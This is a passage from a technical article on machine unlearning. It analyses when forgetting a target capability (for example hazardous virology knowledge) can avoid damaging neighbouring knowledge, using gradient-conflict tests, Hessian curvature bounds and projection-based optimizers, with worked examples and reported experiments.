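Because a harmless step may achieve almost nothing, a practical test has to specify how much forgetting it requires. HAMU (hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning), the algorithm that Chen and colleagues derived from their single-step test, does this with two numbers. $Q$ is the smallest acceptable rise in the forget loss, and $R$ is the maximum length of the step, which has to be short enough for the gradients to predict its effects. Chen and colleagues use the retain gradient $g_r$, although the same mathematics works with $g_n$. At each step, HAMU solves

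$$\text{minimise } g_r\cdot\Delta w \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta w \ge Q, \quad \|\Delta w\| \le R.$$

No step of length $R$ can raise the forget loss by more than about $R\|g_f\|$, so $Q$ can't be larger than that.

HAMU defines the hardness of the problem as the dot product $\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$. If $\kappa$ is at or below $-Q\|g_r\|/R$, the two goals are compatible enough that ordinary training on the retain set already raises the forget loss by $Q$. HAMU then takes the longest allowed step along $-g_r$.

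Otherwise the step has to include some movement along $g_f$. A distance of $Q/\|g_f\|$ in that direction is just enough to gain $Q$. By Pythagoras' theorem, this leaves a distance of $\sqrt{R^2 - Q^2/\|g_f\|^2}$ at right angles to $g_f$, which HAMU uses to lower the retain loss. Movement at right angles to $g_f$ changes the retain loss only through $g_{r\perp}$, the component of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient. The lowest possible change in the retain loss is therefore

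$$F = \frac{\kappa Q}{\|g_f\|^2} - \|g_{r\perp}\|\sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}.$$

The first term is the change caused by forgetting, and the second is the most that the rest of the step can repair. When $F$ is positive, no step within the limit can forget the required amount without harm. This happens when $\kappa$ exceeds the threshold

$$\kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2/R^2}.$$

The table uses gradients of length 1, with $R = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.05$, which give a threshold of $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} = 0.866$.

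| Hardness $\kappa$ | Harm from forgetting | Largest repair | Net change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.069 | −0.039 |
| 0.866 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.038 | +0.007 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 | +0.050 |

The row for 0.6 uses the same angle as the MGDA example, and HAMU's step of about $(-0.039, 0.092)$ points in nearly the same direction as MGDA's $(-0.2, 0.4)$. At 0.9, a single step of this size can't avoid harm, but the harm is small. The forget loss rises by 0.05 and the retain loss by 0.007, whereas a step straight along $g_f$ with the same gain would raise the retain loss by 0.045. So even when some harm is unavoidable, it may be possible to avoid most of the harm a cruder method would cause.

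### What happened when Chen and colleagues tried it

Chen and colleagues first tested hardness on images, where they could control how similar the forget and retain sets were. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and chose a tenth of the images to forget. The forget set was one whole class at a mixing ratio of 0 and a random sample from all ten classes at a ratio of 1. Across five ratios, the correlation between the mixing ratio and estimated hardness was 0.994.

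That number rests on five points, and we would expect the mixing itself to produce a strong relationship, because the average gradients of the two sets become more alike as the sets come to contain the same kinds of image. The other algorithms also did worse as hardness rose, which is better evidence. With one whole class to forget, both HAMU and gradient difference raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss. At a ratio of 0.75, only HAMU noticeably improved on one goal without hurting the other. At a ratio of 1, no algorithm could separate the two losses.

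But there may be little to remove at a ratio of 1. In *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026) retrained a similar classifier without a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The new model misclassified 5.7% of the removed images, the same error rate as on test images. Requiring a large rise in the forget loss here therefore means requiring a worse classifier, and that requirement causes the damage.

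The second test used Llama-2-7B, a language model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on questions about invented authors. The model had to forget 400 questions. In the harder version, 400 of the 4,000 examples in the retain set were paraphrases of those questions. Average hardness rose from 0.00040 to 0.00061, as the theory predicts. We can't tell from these values how close to parallel the gradients were, because a dot product also depends on their lengths.

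Only gradient difference and the version of HAMU described above improved both losses, and HAMU improved them more. HAMU did so even with the paraphrases in the retain set, but the model may still have lost the paraphrased knowledge, because the paraphrases were only a tenth of that set and their loss could rise while the average fell. A developer worried about virology has the same problem if the retain set covers all of biology. The test then needs a gradient computed on virology alone, and ideally a separate one for each neighbouring subject.

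A second version of HAMU fixes the required improvement in retain loss and maximises forgetting. In the Llama-2 test, it slightly worsened the retain loss, although the method's calculations had predicted an improvement at every step. The retain loss did improve with a smaller learning rate. The worsening came from an error in the linear approximation, but it could easily have been mistaken for a real conflict between the goals.

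Chen and colleagues also followed the image classifier over 25 passes through the data at a mixing ratio of 0.5. Hardness increased as unlearning went on, which they attribute to having fewer directions that serve both goals. HAMU's stopping rule checks $\kappa$ against the threshold $\kappa_2$ before each step and ends the run once $\kappa$ crosses it. The rule stopped the runs around the point where the gains began to reverse, but in one case slightly after it, so they suggest stopping a little below the threshold.

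Harmless steps become harder to find as the run continues, so a developer should repeat the test during the run and record how much of the target capability remains when no harmless step can reduce it. The result applies only to that run, since another algorithm might have reached different weights from which the capability could be reduced further without harm.

### The verdict depends on the demand

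For given gradients, the developer's choice of $Q$ and $R$ decides whether harm counts as unavoidable. The threshold condition is equivalent to saying that a harmless step exists when

$$Q \le R\,\|g_f\|\sin\theta,$$

as long as the gradients conflict. In the example with hardness 0.6, $\sin\theta$ is 0.8. Harm is therefore avoidable at $R = 0.1$ for any $Q$ up to 0.08, and unavoidable for anything above it. With hardness 0.9, $Q = 0.05$ is too much, but $Q = 0.04$ is not. As $Q$ approaches zero, the only remaining obstacle is an exactly parallel pair of gradients, which brings us back to Pareto stationarity.

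A developer could therefore turn an "unavoidable" result into an "avoidable" one by requiring less forgetting per step and taking more steps. This is often reasonable. When Chen and colleagues lowered $Q$ on the image task, the classifier took more passes to reach the same forget loss but ended with a better retain loss. A report that harm is locally unavoidable should therefore include $Q$ and $R$, and preferably the angle between the gradients.

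HAMU also usually gives each layer of a network its own share of $Q$. This made computation easier and improved results on the image task, but it can miss harmless steps. In the earlier example with $g_n = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (1, 3)$, suppose each weight is a separate layer. The two gradients are parallel within each layer, so there is no harmless step within either layer, although there is one that changes both. The stopping rule for this version adds up the harmless gains available within each layer. Both are zero here, so the rule would end the run too early. Before claiming that harm is unavoidable, a developer should compute the angle over all the weights together.

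### Noise from small batches

Computing a gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so HAMU estimates it at each step from a small batch of examples. Chen and colleagues warn that fluctuations between batches can trigger the stopping rule too early. They suggest averaging the hardness over several steps, or stopping only after the rule has triggered several times.

Noise can also bias the test the other way. Suppose the true forget and retain gradients are identical, each with length 1, so every step that forgets does harm. Suppose also that each batch adds independent random noise of length 1. In a space with billions of dimensions, the two noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true gradient. The dot product of the two batch gradients stays close to 1, but each gradient's length grows to about 1.41. The cosine of the angle between them therefore falls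 from 1 to about 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.866. The test would find a "harmless" step, but that step would keep the loss level only on the retain batch and raise it on the full retain set.

The developer can correct for this by estimating each squared length as the dot product of two gradients from independent batches of the same data. On average, this equals the squared length of the true gradient, because the noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other. In the example, each squared length would be about 1 instead of 2, and the cosine would return to about 1. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) uses two independent batches in this way to remove a similar bias from the calculation of MGDA's weights. Larger batches also reduce the bias.

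MGDA is also sensitive to noise. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) proves that the error in MGDA's direction is at most proportional to the error in the gradients when the gradients are well separated. In general, the error can grow as fast as the square root of the noise, so an error of 0.0001 in the gradients could become one of around 0.01 in the direction. With two objectives, this greater sensitivity arises when the gradients of the objectives being minimised are nearly identical, which in unlearning means that the goals agree. Strongly conflicting goals usually avoid this case, but near a stationary point the MGDA vector is very short, so even a proportional error can reverse it.

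### Stationary points that are not limits

A run of MGDA ends at a Pareto stationary point, which is not necessarily the limit of what unlearning can achieve. In *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, Ye and Liu (2021) define a local Pareto optimum as a set of weights that no nearby set dominates, and a global optimum as one that no other set dominates. A stationary point may be neither, and Ye and Liu note that the point MGDA reaches depends on where it starts, in a way that is hard to control.

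Even very simple unlearning problems lack the convexity that would make stationary points optimal, because raising a bowl-shaped forget loss means minimizing its negative, which is not convex. Take a model with one weight, $w$, a forget loss of $w^2$ and a neighbour loss of $(w+2)^2$. At $w = 1$, the gradients are 2 and 6, so both losses rise in the same direction and the model is Pareto stationary. The forget loss is 1 and the neighbour loss is 9. At $w = -2$, the forget loss is 4 and the neighbour loss is 0, which is better on both objectives. To get there in small steps, the weight has to pass through zero, where the forget loss is lowest and the model performs best on the target capability. An algorithm that must improve both objectives at every small step therefore cannot reach $w = -2$ from $w = 1$.

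*FUPareto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical version of this problem in federated learning, where many participants train one shared image classifier without pooling their data. The goal was to remove the influence of some participants. According to the paper, methods that look for steps that help both forgetting and the remaining participants' performance tend to get stuck at stationary points before forgetting is complete. On a dataset of 100 image classes, one such method, FUGAS, cut the success rate of an attack used to detect the removed participant's influence from 51.7% to only 33.5%. Accuracy for the remaining participants stayed at 46.0%.

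Their own algorithm alternates between two kinds of step. It takes MGDA steps until it can't find a step size that improves every objective enough. It then removes the part of the forget gradient that overlaps with the retained participants' gradients and moves in the remaining direction. This second step may harm the retained participants slightly, but later MGDA steps repair the damage. In the same setting, the algorithm reduced the attack's success rate to 0.3%, with 47.5% accuracy for the retained participants. This model dominated FUGAS's final model, so FUGAS had not reached the best possible result. The two methods differ in other ways, including the forgetting objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from escaping stationary points.

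There is another reason to doubt that such runs had reached exact stationary points. If a single participant's forget gradient were parallel to a single retained gradient, removing the overlap would leave no direction to move in. The second kind of step was useful because part of the forget gradient remained. When Wang and colleagues stopped removing the overlap, accuracy for the retained participants on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.9% to 43.6%. A stalled optimizer therefore doesn't establish that harm is locally unavoidable, and the developer still has to measure the gradients where it stalled.

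Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, handle stagnation differently, by allowing each step to do a little harm. They set a tolerance for how fast the retain loss may rise and look for the most forgetting within it. With a tolerance of zero, their algorithm halts when the two goals are exactly opposed, but with a positive tolerance it keeps going. The total harm is limited to roughly the sum, over all steps, of the tolerance multiplied by the step size. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, a thousand steps could add about 0.1 to the retain loss. This is a sensible way to use a fixed allowance of damage, but it doesn't show whether the damage was necessary.

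### When the neighbour gradient is close to zero

Zhou and colleagues also argue that MGDA is poorly suited to unlearning. Training has already left little room to lower the retain loss, so an algorithm that must improve both goals can hardly change the model. If no room is left, the retain gradient is zero and the model counts as Pareto stationary before any unlearning, whatever the target capability is.

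In the earlier example, if $g_f$ stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the neighbour gradient shrinks from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.01, 0)$, the angle between the gradients stays the same, but the MGDA step improves each goal by about 0.00006 instead of 0.2. A step along $(0, 1)$ would still raise the forget loss by 0.8 per unit of distance and leave the neighbour loss unchanged to first order. MGDA doesn't take this step because it maximizes the improvement on whichever goal improves least, and the neighbour loss has almost no room to improve. A short MGDA vector can therefore mean either that the goals conflict or that the model is well trained.

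HAMU's threshold avoids this problem if $R$ is fixed, because shrinking $g_r$ shrinks $\kappa$ and $\kappa_2$ equally. But in their experiments, Chen and colleagues set $R$ to the learning rate times the length of the retain gradient, and usually set $Q$ to half the learning rate. They capped the lengths of both the retain and forget gradients at 1. If the retain gradient is shorter than 0.5, the step is therefore too short to gain $Q$, and the algorithm stops. A developer who sees HAMU stop should check which condition ended the run before concluding that the goals conflict.

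It is also uncertain how often the retain gradient really is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues offer this as an argument, illustrated with a diagram, and Chen and colleagues' language model is a counterexample. In a separate experiment with AdamW, a standard optimizer, they measured how well the model predicted individual tokens after three passes of each method:

| Method | Change in retain loss | Retain accuracy | Change in forget loss | Forget accuracy |
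|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 92.4% | 0 | 90.7% |
| Further training on the retain set | −0.216 | 99.7% | −0.104 | 94.1% |
| HAMU, set amount of forgetting | −0.151 | 97.6% | +2.075 | 75.4% |
| HAMU, set improvement in retention | −0.008 | 93.1% | +4.372 | 66.3% |
| Gradient difference | +1.452 | 76.9% | +11.284 | 48.5% |

The original model was not fully trained on its retain set, and ordinary further training raised its retain accuracy to 99.7%. Both versions of HAMU also raised retain accuracy above the original model's while removing the targeted knowledge, so they count as harmless by the usual standard. But the first version ended about 2 points below further training, and the second almost 7 points below. Some of the apparent harmlessness came from finishing the model's training, which could have hidden damage from unlearning. Gradient difference did far more damage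 but also caused far more forgetting, so we can't tell from the table which method does less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

A large language model may have similar room to improve on neighbouring knowledge. Its original training minimised the average loss over all its training text, and virology was a tiny part of that text. The gradient on virology text alone could therefore be far from zero even if the gradient on the whole training set is close to zero. To check whether a step is harmless, a developer can compare the unlearned model with a second copy trained on the same neighbouring data for the same number of steps, but without unlearning.

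If the neighbour gradient really is zero, the first-order test cannot show whether a small step does harm. Suppose a model has two weights, both at zero, and the forget gradient is still $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the neighbour loss is $x^2/2$, where $x$ is the first weight, the developer can raise the second weight by 0.1 and add 0.08 to the forget loss without harm. If the neighbour loss also includes $50y^2$, where $y$ is the second weight, the same step adds 0.5 to it. The gradients are the same in both cases, and only the curvature of the neighbour loss differs.

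## Estimating the least possible damage from curvature

When the neighbour gradient is close to zero, the damage from a small step depends on curvature, which describes how sharply the neighbour loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. A matrix known as the Hessian, $H$, holds the curvature in every direction. Its entries are the second derivatives of the neighbour loss, one for each pair of weights. If the gradient is zero, a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights raises the neighbour loss by about

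$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w.$$

A developer can use curvature to estimate the least damage that any small step must do for a given amount of forgetting, then compare that estimate with the damage a method actually did.

### The cheapest step

Let $g$ be the forget gradient and $Q$ the required rise in the forget loss. We want the step $\Delta w$ that satisfies $g\cdot\Delta w = Q$ and raises the neighbour loss least. Suppose for now that the neighbour loss curves upwards in every direction.

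After the step, the neighbour gradient is $H\Delta w$. If this weren't a multiple of $g$, a further adjustment at right angles to $g$ could lower the neighbour loss without changing the forget loss, so the step wouldn't have been the cheapest. The cheapest step therefore satisfies $H\Delta w = \mu g$ for some number $\mu$, which gives $\Delta w = \mu H^{-1}g$. The requirement $g\cdot\Delta w = Q$ fixes $\mu$ at $Q/(g^\top H^{-1}g)$, and the damage comes to

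$$\frac{Q^2}{2\,g^\top H^{-1}g}.$$

The table applies this to a model with two weights, where $g = (1, 1)$ and $Q = 1$. The plain gradient step, which moves straight along $g$, is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in every row.

| Curvature $H$ | Cheapest step | Least damage | Damage from the plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 0.1) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| diag(10, 10) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
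| diag(10, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the optimizer causes about 96% of the damage, because it moves both weights equally even though moving the second the same distance does a hundred times less damage. In the second row, the two steps are the same, so a better optimizer would not reduce the damage. In the third, the second weight is perfectly flat for the neighbour, so the least damage is zero to second order. This happens whenever $g$ has a component along a flat direction, however small, but a small component requires a long step. With $g = (1, 0.001)$, avoiding all second-order damage would mean moving the second weight by 1,000, far beyond the region where the approximation is useful. An estimate of the least damage should therefore include the length of the step.

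The same formula appears in Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method by Babak Hassibi and David Stork for shrinking neural networks. The method deletes one weight and adjusts the others to compensate. Deleting a weight with value $w_q$ changes it by $-w_q$, so $g$ has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The least damage is then $w_q^2$ divided by twice the matching diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$.

The derivation also suggests a way to check an unlearned model for avoidable damage, which is whatever a repair can restore without undoing the forgetting. After the plain step in the first row, the neighbour gradient is $(5, 0.05)$. The developer can lower the first weight by 0.49 and raise the second by the same amount, which removes nearly all the damage and leaves the forget loss unchanged. After the least damaging step, the forget and neighbour gradients are parallel, so no such repair exists.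 In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried similar repairs on language models at several stages of unlearning by different methods, training each model back towards the original while preserving the forgetting. The repairs generally moved the model's activations closer to the original's with little effect on forgetting, but the amount of ability they restored varied by method.

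### A minimum cost for pretrained knowledge

Chew and colleagues, who built the GEMMU benchmark, derive their minimum damage for pretrained knowledge from an assumption about curvature. Their Proposition 1 has two parts. The first covers knowledge added by fine-tuning, such as facts about TOFU's invented authors. The developer can remove this knowledge by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, which causes no damage relative to that earlier model.

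The second part concerns a target that was already in the original model. It uses a score for the target and another for retained knowledge, such as the average log-probability of the correct answers. Removal has to lower the target score by at least $\gamma$. Within some region around the original weights, Chew and colleagues assume that:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance that the weights move.
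- The gradient of the retained score at the original weights has length at most $\varepsilon_0$, so small changes can improve it only slowly.
- Moving a distance $d$ in any direction puts the retained score at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what its gradient alone would predict, where $\mu$ is positive.

By the first assumption, the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. Over a distance $d$, the gradient can add at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ to the retained score and the curvature takes away at least $\mu d^2/2$, so the net loss is at least $d(\mu d/2 - \varepsilon_0)$. Chew and colleagues also require $\varepsilon_0$ to be less than $\mu\gamma/2K$, which makes the bracket positive at every distance that achieves the removal. The expression then grows with $d$, and putting in the shortest possible distance gives

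$$\text{retention cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0.$$

If $\varepsilon_0$ is zero, this is the earlier formula with the curvature in every direction set to the lowest value, $\mu$. In the first row of the table, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $K$ is $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 0.025, half the true minimum. In the second row, the bound is exactly 2.5. In the third, the lowest curvature is zero, so there is no positive bound, although the first two assumptions still hold.

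The bound therefore depends mainly on the third assumption. Chew and colleagues use it to formalise the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge, so the proof assumes the entanglement a developer would want to test for. The assumption also penalises every movement of the weights equally, whether or not it affects the target. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it is "a strong assumption" and describe the bound as conditional. Even if the assumption holds, the bound covers only weights near the original ones, so it would show that damage is unavoidable only among those weights.

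### Do trained networks have flat directions?

Many networks have exactly flat directions because of symmetry. If a hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output on any input. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that symmetries in certain small networks of width $h$ produce on the order of $h^2$ flat directions, whatever the data. A single such direction makes Chew and colleagues' third assumption false as stated.

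But a symmetry of this kind doesn't help with unlearning. It also leaves the model's answers to dangerous questions unchanged, so the forget gradient has no component along it. A weaker version of the assumption, covering only movements that change the model's output, could still be true. To avoid damage, the developer needs a direction that is flat for the neighbour and steep for the target.

Nearly flat directions are also common. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed the full Hessian of small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights and found that about 23 directions carried most of the curvature. Across the rest, curvature declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of "flat" directions depends on the cutoff chosen. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) likewise found curvature near zero in most directions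 of a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

A count of flat directions doesn't depend on $g$, so it can't show whether moving along them would affect the target. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes most of the low-curvature directions in fully connected networks to approximate symmetries. If the same is true of large language models, many of their nearly flat directions would barely affect the target either. A developer therefore has to compute $g^\top H^{-1}g$ for the particular target and neighbour.

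Some directions may even curve downwards. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the curvature of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on Wikipedia text and found large negative values. Moving the weights far enough in those directions would lower the loss, so the third assumption fails and the formula for the least damage no longer applies. They describe this result as only indicative, partly because they didn't know what data the model had been trained on.

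### Approximating curvature in large models

For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, as *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) does. This ignores interactions between weights, so it can greatly overestimate the least possible damage, or underestimate it. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.99. If $g = (1, -1)$ and $Q = 1$, the least damage is 0.0025, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.25, which is 100 times too high. If $g = (1, 1)$, the least damage is about 0.5, and the approximation still gives 0.25, about half the true value.

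Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps many of the interactions between weights in the same layer. For each weight matrix, it stores two matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers, compared with about 280 trillion for the full curvature matrix.

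Two comparisons favour K-FAC. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) removed a small language model's knowledge of invented authors, and K-FAC gave much better trade-offs than the diagonal approximation. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They had trained it on handwritten digits, and then taught it to recognise clothing while allowing changes only in directions in which the loss on digits was nearly flat. K-FAC came reasonably close to the trade-off curve from the exact Hessian.

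K-FAC still ignores interactions between layers. When Granziol and Juarev left these out for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average error in the Hessian's effect on a random direction was 94% of the size of the correct answer, and for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model it was 121%. Their random directions involved every layer at once, so the error may be smaller for an edit to a few layers. K-FAC can help a developer find a less damaging step, whose damage they can then measure directly, but its estimate of the least damage is not a proven lower bound.

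Inverting the matrix adds another problem, because $H^{-1}$ gives the most weight to the flattest directions, which are the hardest to estimate. McKinney and colleagues report that the matrix is often close to having no inverse, so they add a small constant to the curvature in every direction (damping). Damping can make the least damage appear positive when it is zero. With curvature diag(10, 0), for example, the least damage is zero, but after adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries the formula gives 0.05. The developer should check whether the estimate keeps falling as the constant shrinks.

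These methods also avoid the problem of negative curvature by changing what counts as damage. McKinney and colleagues measure how far the model's predictions on retained text move from the original model's. This quantity starts at zero and can't go below it, so its curvature there can't be negative, even if the original model was not fully trained. But it also counts improved predictions as damage, so the smallest change in predictions is not necessarily the smallest loss of ability.

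### Editing models along low-curvature directions

McKinney and colleagues' method, K-FADE, moves the weights along $H^{-1}g$, the direction estimated to do the least damage for a given amount of removal. They took four steps to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and four more for computer security, estimating the curvature again before each step. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell to 30.1%, compared with the 30.4% they measured for RMU, and the two methods' computer security scores were also within a point. On 30,000 everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the model's predictions by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU. Nearly half of RMU's disturbance to ordinary use was therefore avoidable at about the same level of removal. The MMLU scores were 57.2% and 57.5%, too close to distinguish the methods.

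The remaining disturbance was concentrated near the target. After K-FADE, the model produced gibberish on a narrow range of subjects, especially cell biology, virology and genetics. For the biology steps, McKinney and colleagues had estimated curvature only on Wikipedia text, so the estimates contained little information about which changes would harm the model's performance on virology.

An average over broad text can hide this kind of harm. Suppose 1% of the retained text is virology, with curvature diag(10, 10), and the rest has curvature diag(10, 0). The average is diag(10, 0.1), as in the first row of the table. The step that raises the average loss least raises it by only 0.05, but it raises the virology loss by 4.9. That is nearly twice the 2.5 caused by the plain gradient step, because the step moves almost entirely in the direction that is flat for most text but not for virology.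 As with the gradient test, virology needs a separate estimate.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar pattern when they tried to stop a model from reciting its training text. Each memorised passage has sharp curvature in its own directions. These directions differ between passages, so their average curvature is low, while directions that many inputs share keep a high average curvature. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. In three layers, they kept the highest-curvature parts of two weight matrices, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

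They compared this with Balanced Subnet, a method that learns from examples of text to forget and text to keep which individual weights to switch off. The table shows the percentage of passages recited exactly, followed by scores on four tests of ability.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
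| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| The same quiz with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Arithmetic and recall of facts got worse along with memorisation, but logical reasoning held up. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts dropped most. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on some common facts hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall depend on narrowly used directions in the weights, though they can't say whether these directions store memorised answers or carry out precise calculations.

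The curvature edit's result doesn't show that removing memorised text must harm arithmetic. Balanced Subnet removed nearly as much of the training text and lost 6.5 points on the word problems, compared with almost 23 for the curvature edit. But Balanced Subnet left far more of the historical quotes intact, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage removing memorisation more widely would do.

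Ikram and colleagues also used low-curvature directions but kept arithmetic intact. They taught Llama 3 8B 3,000 new facts, using curvature estimated on Wikipedia to block changes in sensitive directions. The model's score on the same arithmetic benchmark rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 50.0% and taught the model fewer of the facts, with 46.8% answered correctly compared with 80.5% under the curvature method. Most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning was therefore avoidable. Merullo and colleagues' result probably differs because they made a larger change. They deleted everything the chosen matrices held in low-curvature directions, whereas Ikram and colleagues added an adjustment along them. Removing a whole field of knowledge may need a change closer to that deletion.

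### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

Larger changes take the weights beyond the region where $H$ describes the loss well. If the neighbour loss is $50y^4$ for some weight $y$, its curvature at $y = 0$ is zero, so the formula predicts no damage. Moving $y$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.005, but moving it to 1 raises the loss by 50. The approximation can also overestimate the damage, since the loss may level off or fall again further away. To keep their estimate up to date, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the curvature in their small classifier whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

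Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use the quadratic approximation to put an upper bound on the damage. They restrict each layer's update to low-curvature directions, which caps the layer's contribution to the damage at half the highest curvature allowed times the squared length of the update. This cap also depends on the K-FAC approximation. A developer can use it to plan a cautious edit, because a low cap would suggest that the edit is safe. A high cap wouldn't show that damage is unavoidable, since the actual damage could be much lower.

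The formula is also limited on the forgetting side because it assumes that the forget loss rises linearly and treats that rise as removal. McKinney and colleagues tested the second assumption by fine-tuning their unlearned model for 200 steps on harmless biology papers, and the model recovered nearly all of its accuracy on dangerous biology questions. The small disturbance they measured therefore came from suppressing the knowledge rather than removing it.

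## Trying optimizers that resolve gradient conflict

Gradients and curvature only predict what a step will do, so a developer can learn more by taking many carefully chosen steps and measuring the finished model. Several unlearning methods keep the usual forget and retain losses and change only how the two gradients are combined into a step. If such a method removes as much of the target capability as an older one and does less damage, the older method's extra damage was avoidable.

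### Removing the conflicting part of the step

The simplest approach is PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for training one network on several tasks. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that works against the other. Unlearning methods usually adjust only the forget gradient. *MAAT* (2026) does so whenever the forget and retain gradients have a positive dot product. With the neighbour gradient in place of the retain gradient, the new direction is

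$$g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_n}{\|g_n\|^2}\,g_n.$$

In the MGDA example, the neighbour gradient was $(1, 0)$ and the forget gradient was $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so the projection subtracts $0.6 \times (1, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0.8)$. A step in this direction changes the neighbour loss by $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0$ and the forget loss by $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ times the step size. This is the direction of the fastest harmless step, so no other rule could forget faster with these two gradients without changing the neighbour loss.

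*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula by looking for the harmless step closest to the one the forgetting method would have taken. The method, gradient rectified unlearning, also averages recent retain gradients to reduce noise from small batches, and caps the length of each step. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the projection removes the whole step. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch of forget data and continuing. But if the gradients on the full datasets are parallel, the new batch's gradient differs in direction only by chance, so continuing doesn't show that a harmless step exists.

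Zhou and colleagues' method, EUPMU, allows a little harm at each step, so it subtracts less of the neighbour gradient. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would subtract 0.5 times the neighbour gradient instead of 0.6. The step becomes $(0.1, 0.8)$, which adds 0.1 to the neighbour loss and 0.70 to the forget loss. Computing two separate gradients roughly doubles the work, so EUPMU uses the last step to estimate how much to subtract. If the retain loss rose faster than the tolerance allows, the method gives retention more weight in the next step. Otherwise, it gives retention less weight. Zhou and colleagues call this implicit gradient surgery. They tested EUPMU on image classifiers and image generators.

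These projections protect only the average loss on the retain set. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) contrasts them with stricter methods that keep the step at right angles to the gradient of every retained example. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning*, take a similar approach, using the gradients from a small retain batch. Suppose a model has three weights, with gradients of $(1, 0, 0)$ for virology, $(0, 1, 0)$ for genetics and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ for the target. Projecting the target gradient against the average of the other two gives $(0.4, -0.4, 0.6)$. The average loss on virology and genetics stays level, but the virology loss rises by 0.4 and the genetics loss falls by 0.4. The stricter projection gives $(0, 0, 0.6)$, which harms neither subject but raises the forget loss by 0.36 instead of 0.68. The stricter projection still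 can't protect a subject missing from the batch. It also ignores curvature, although smaller steps reduce the resulting drift.

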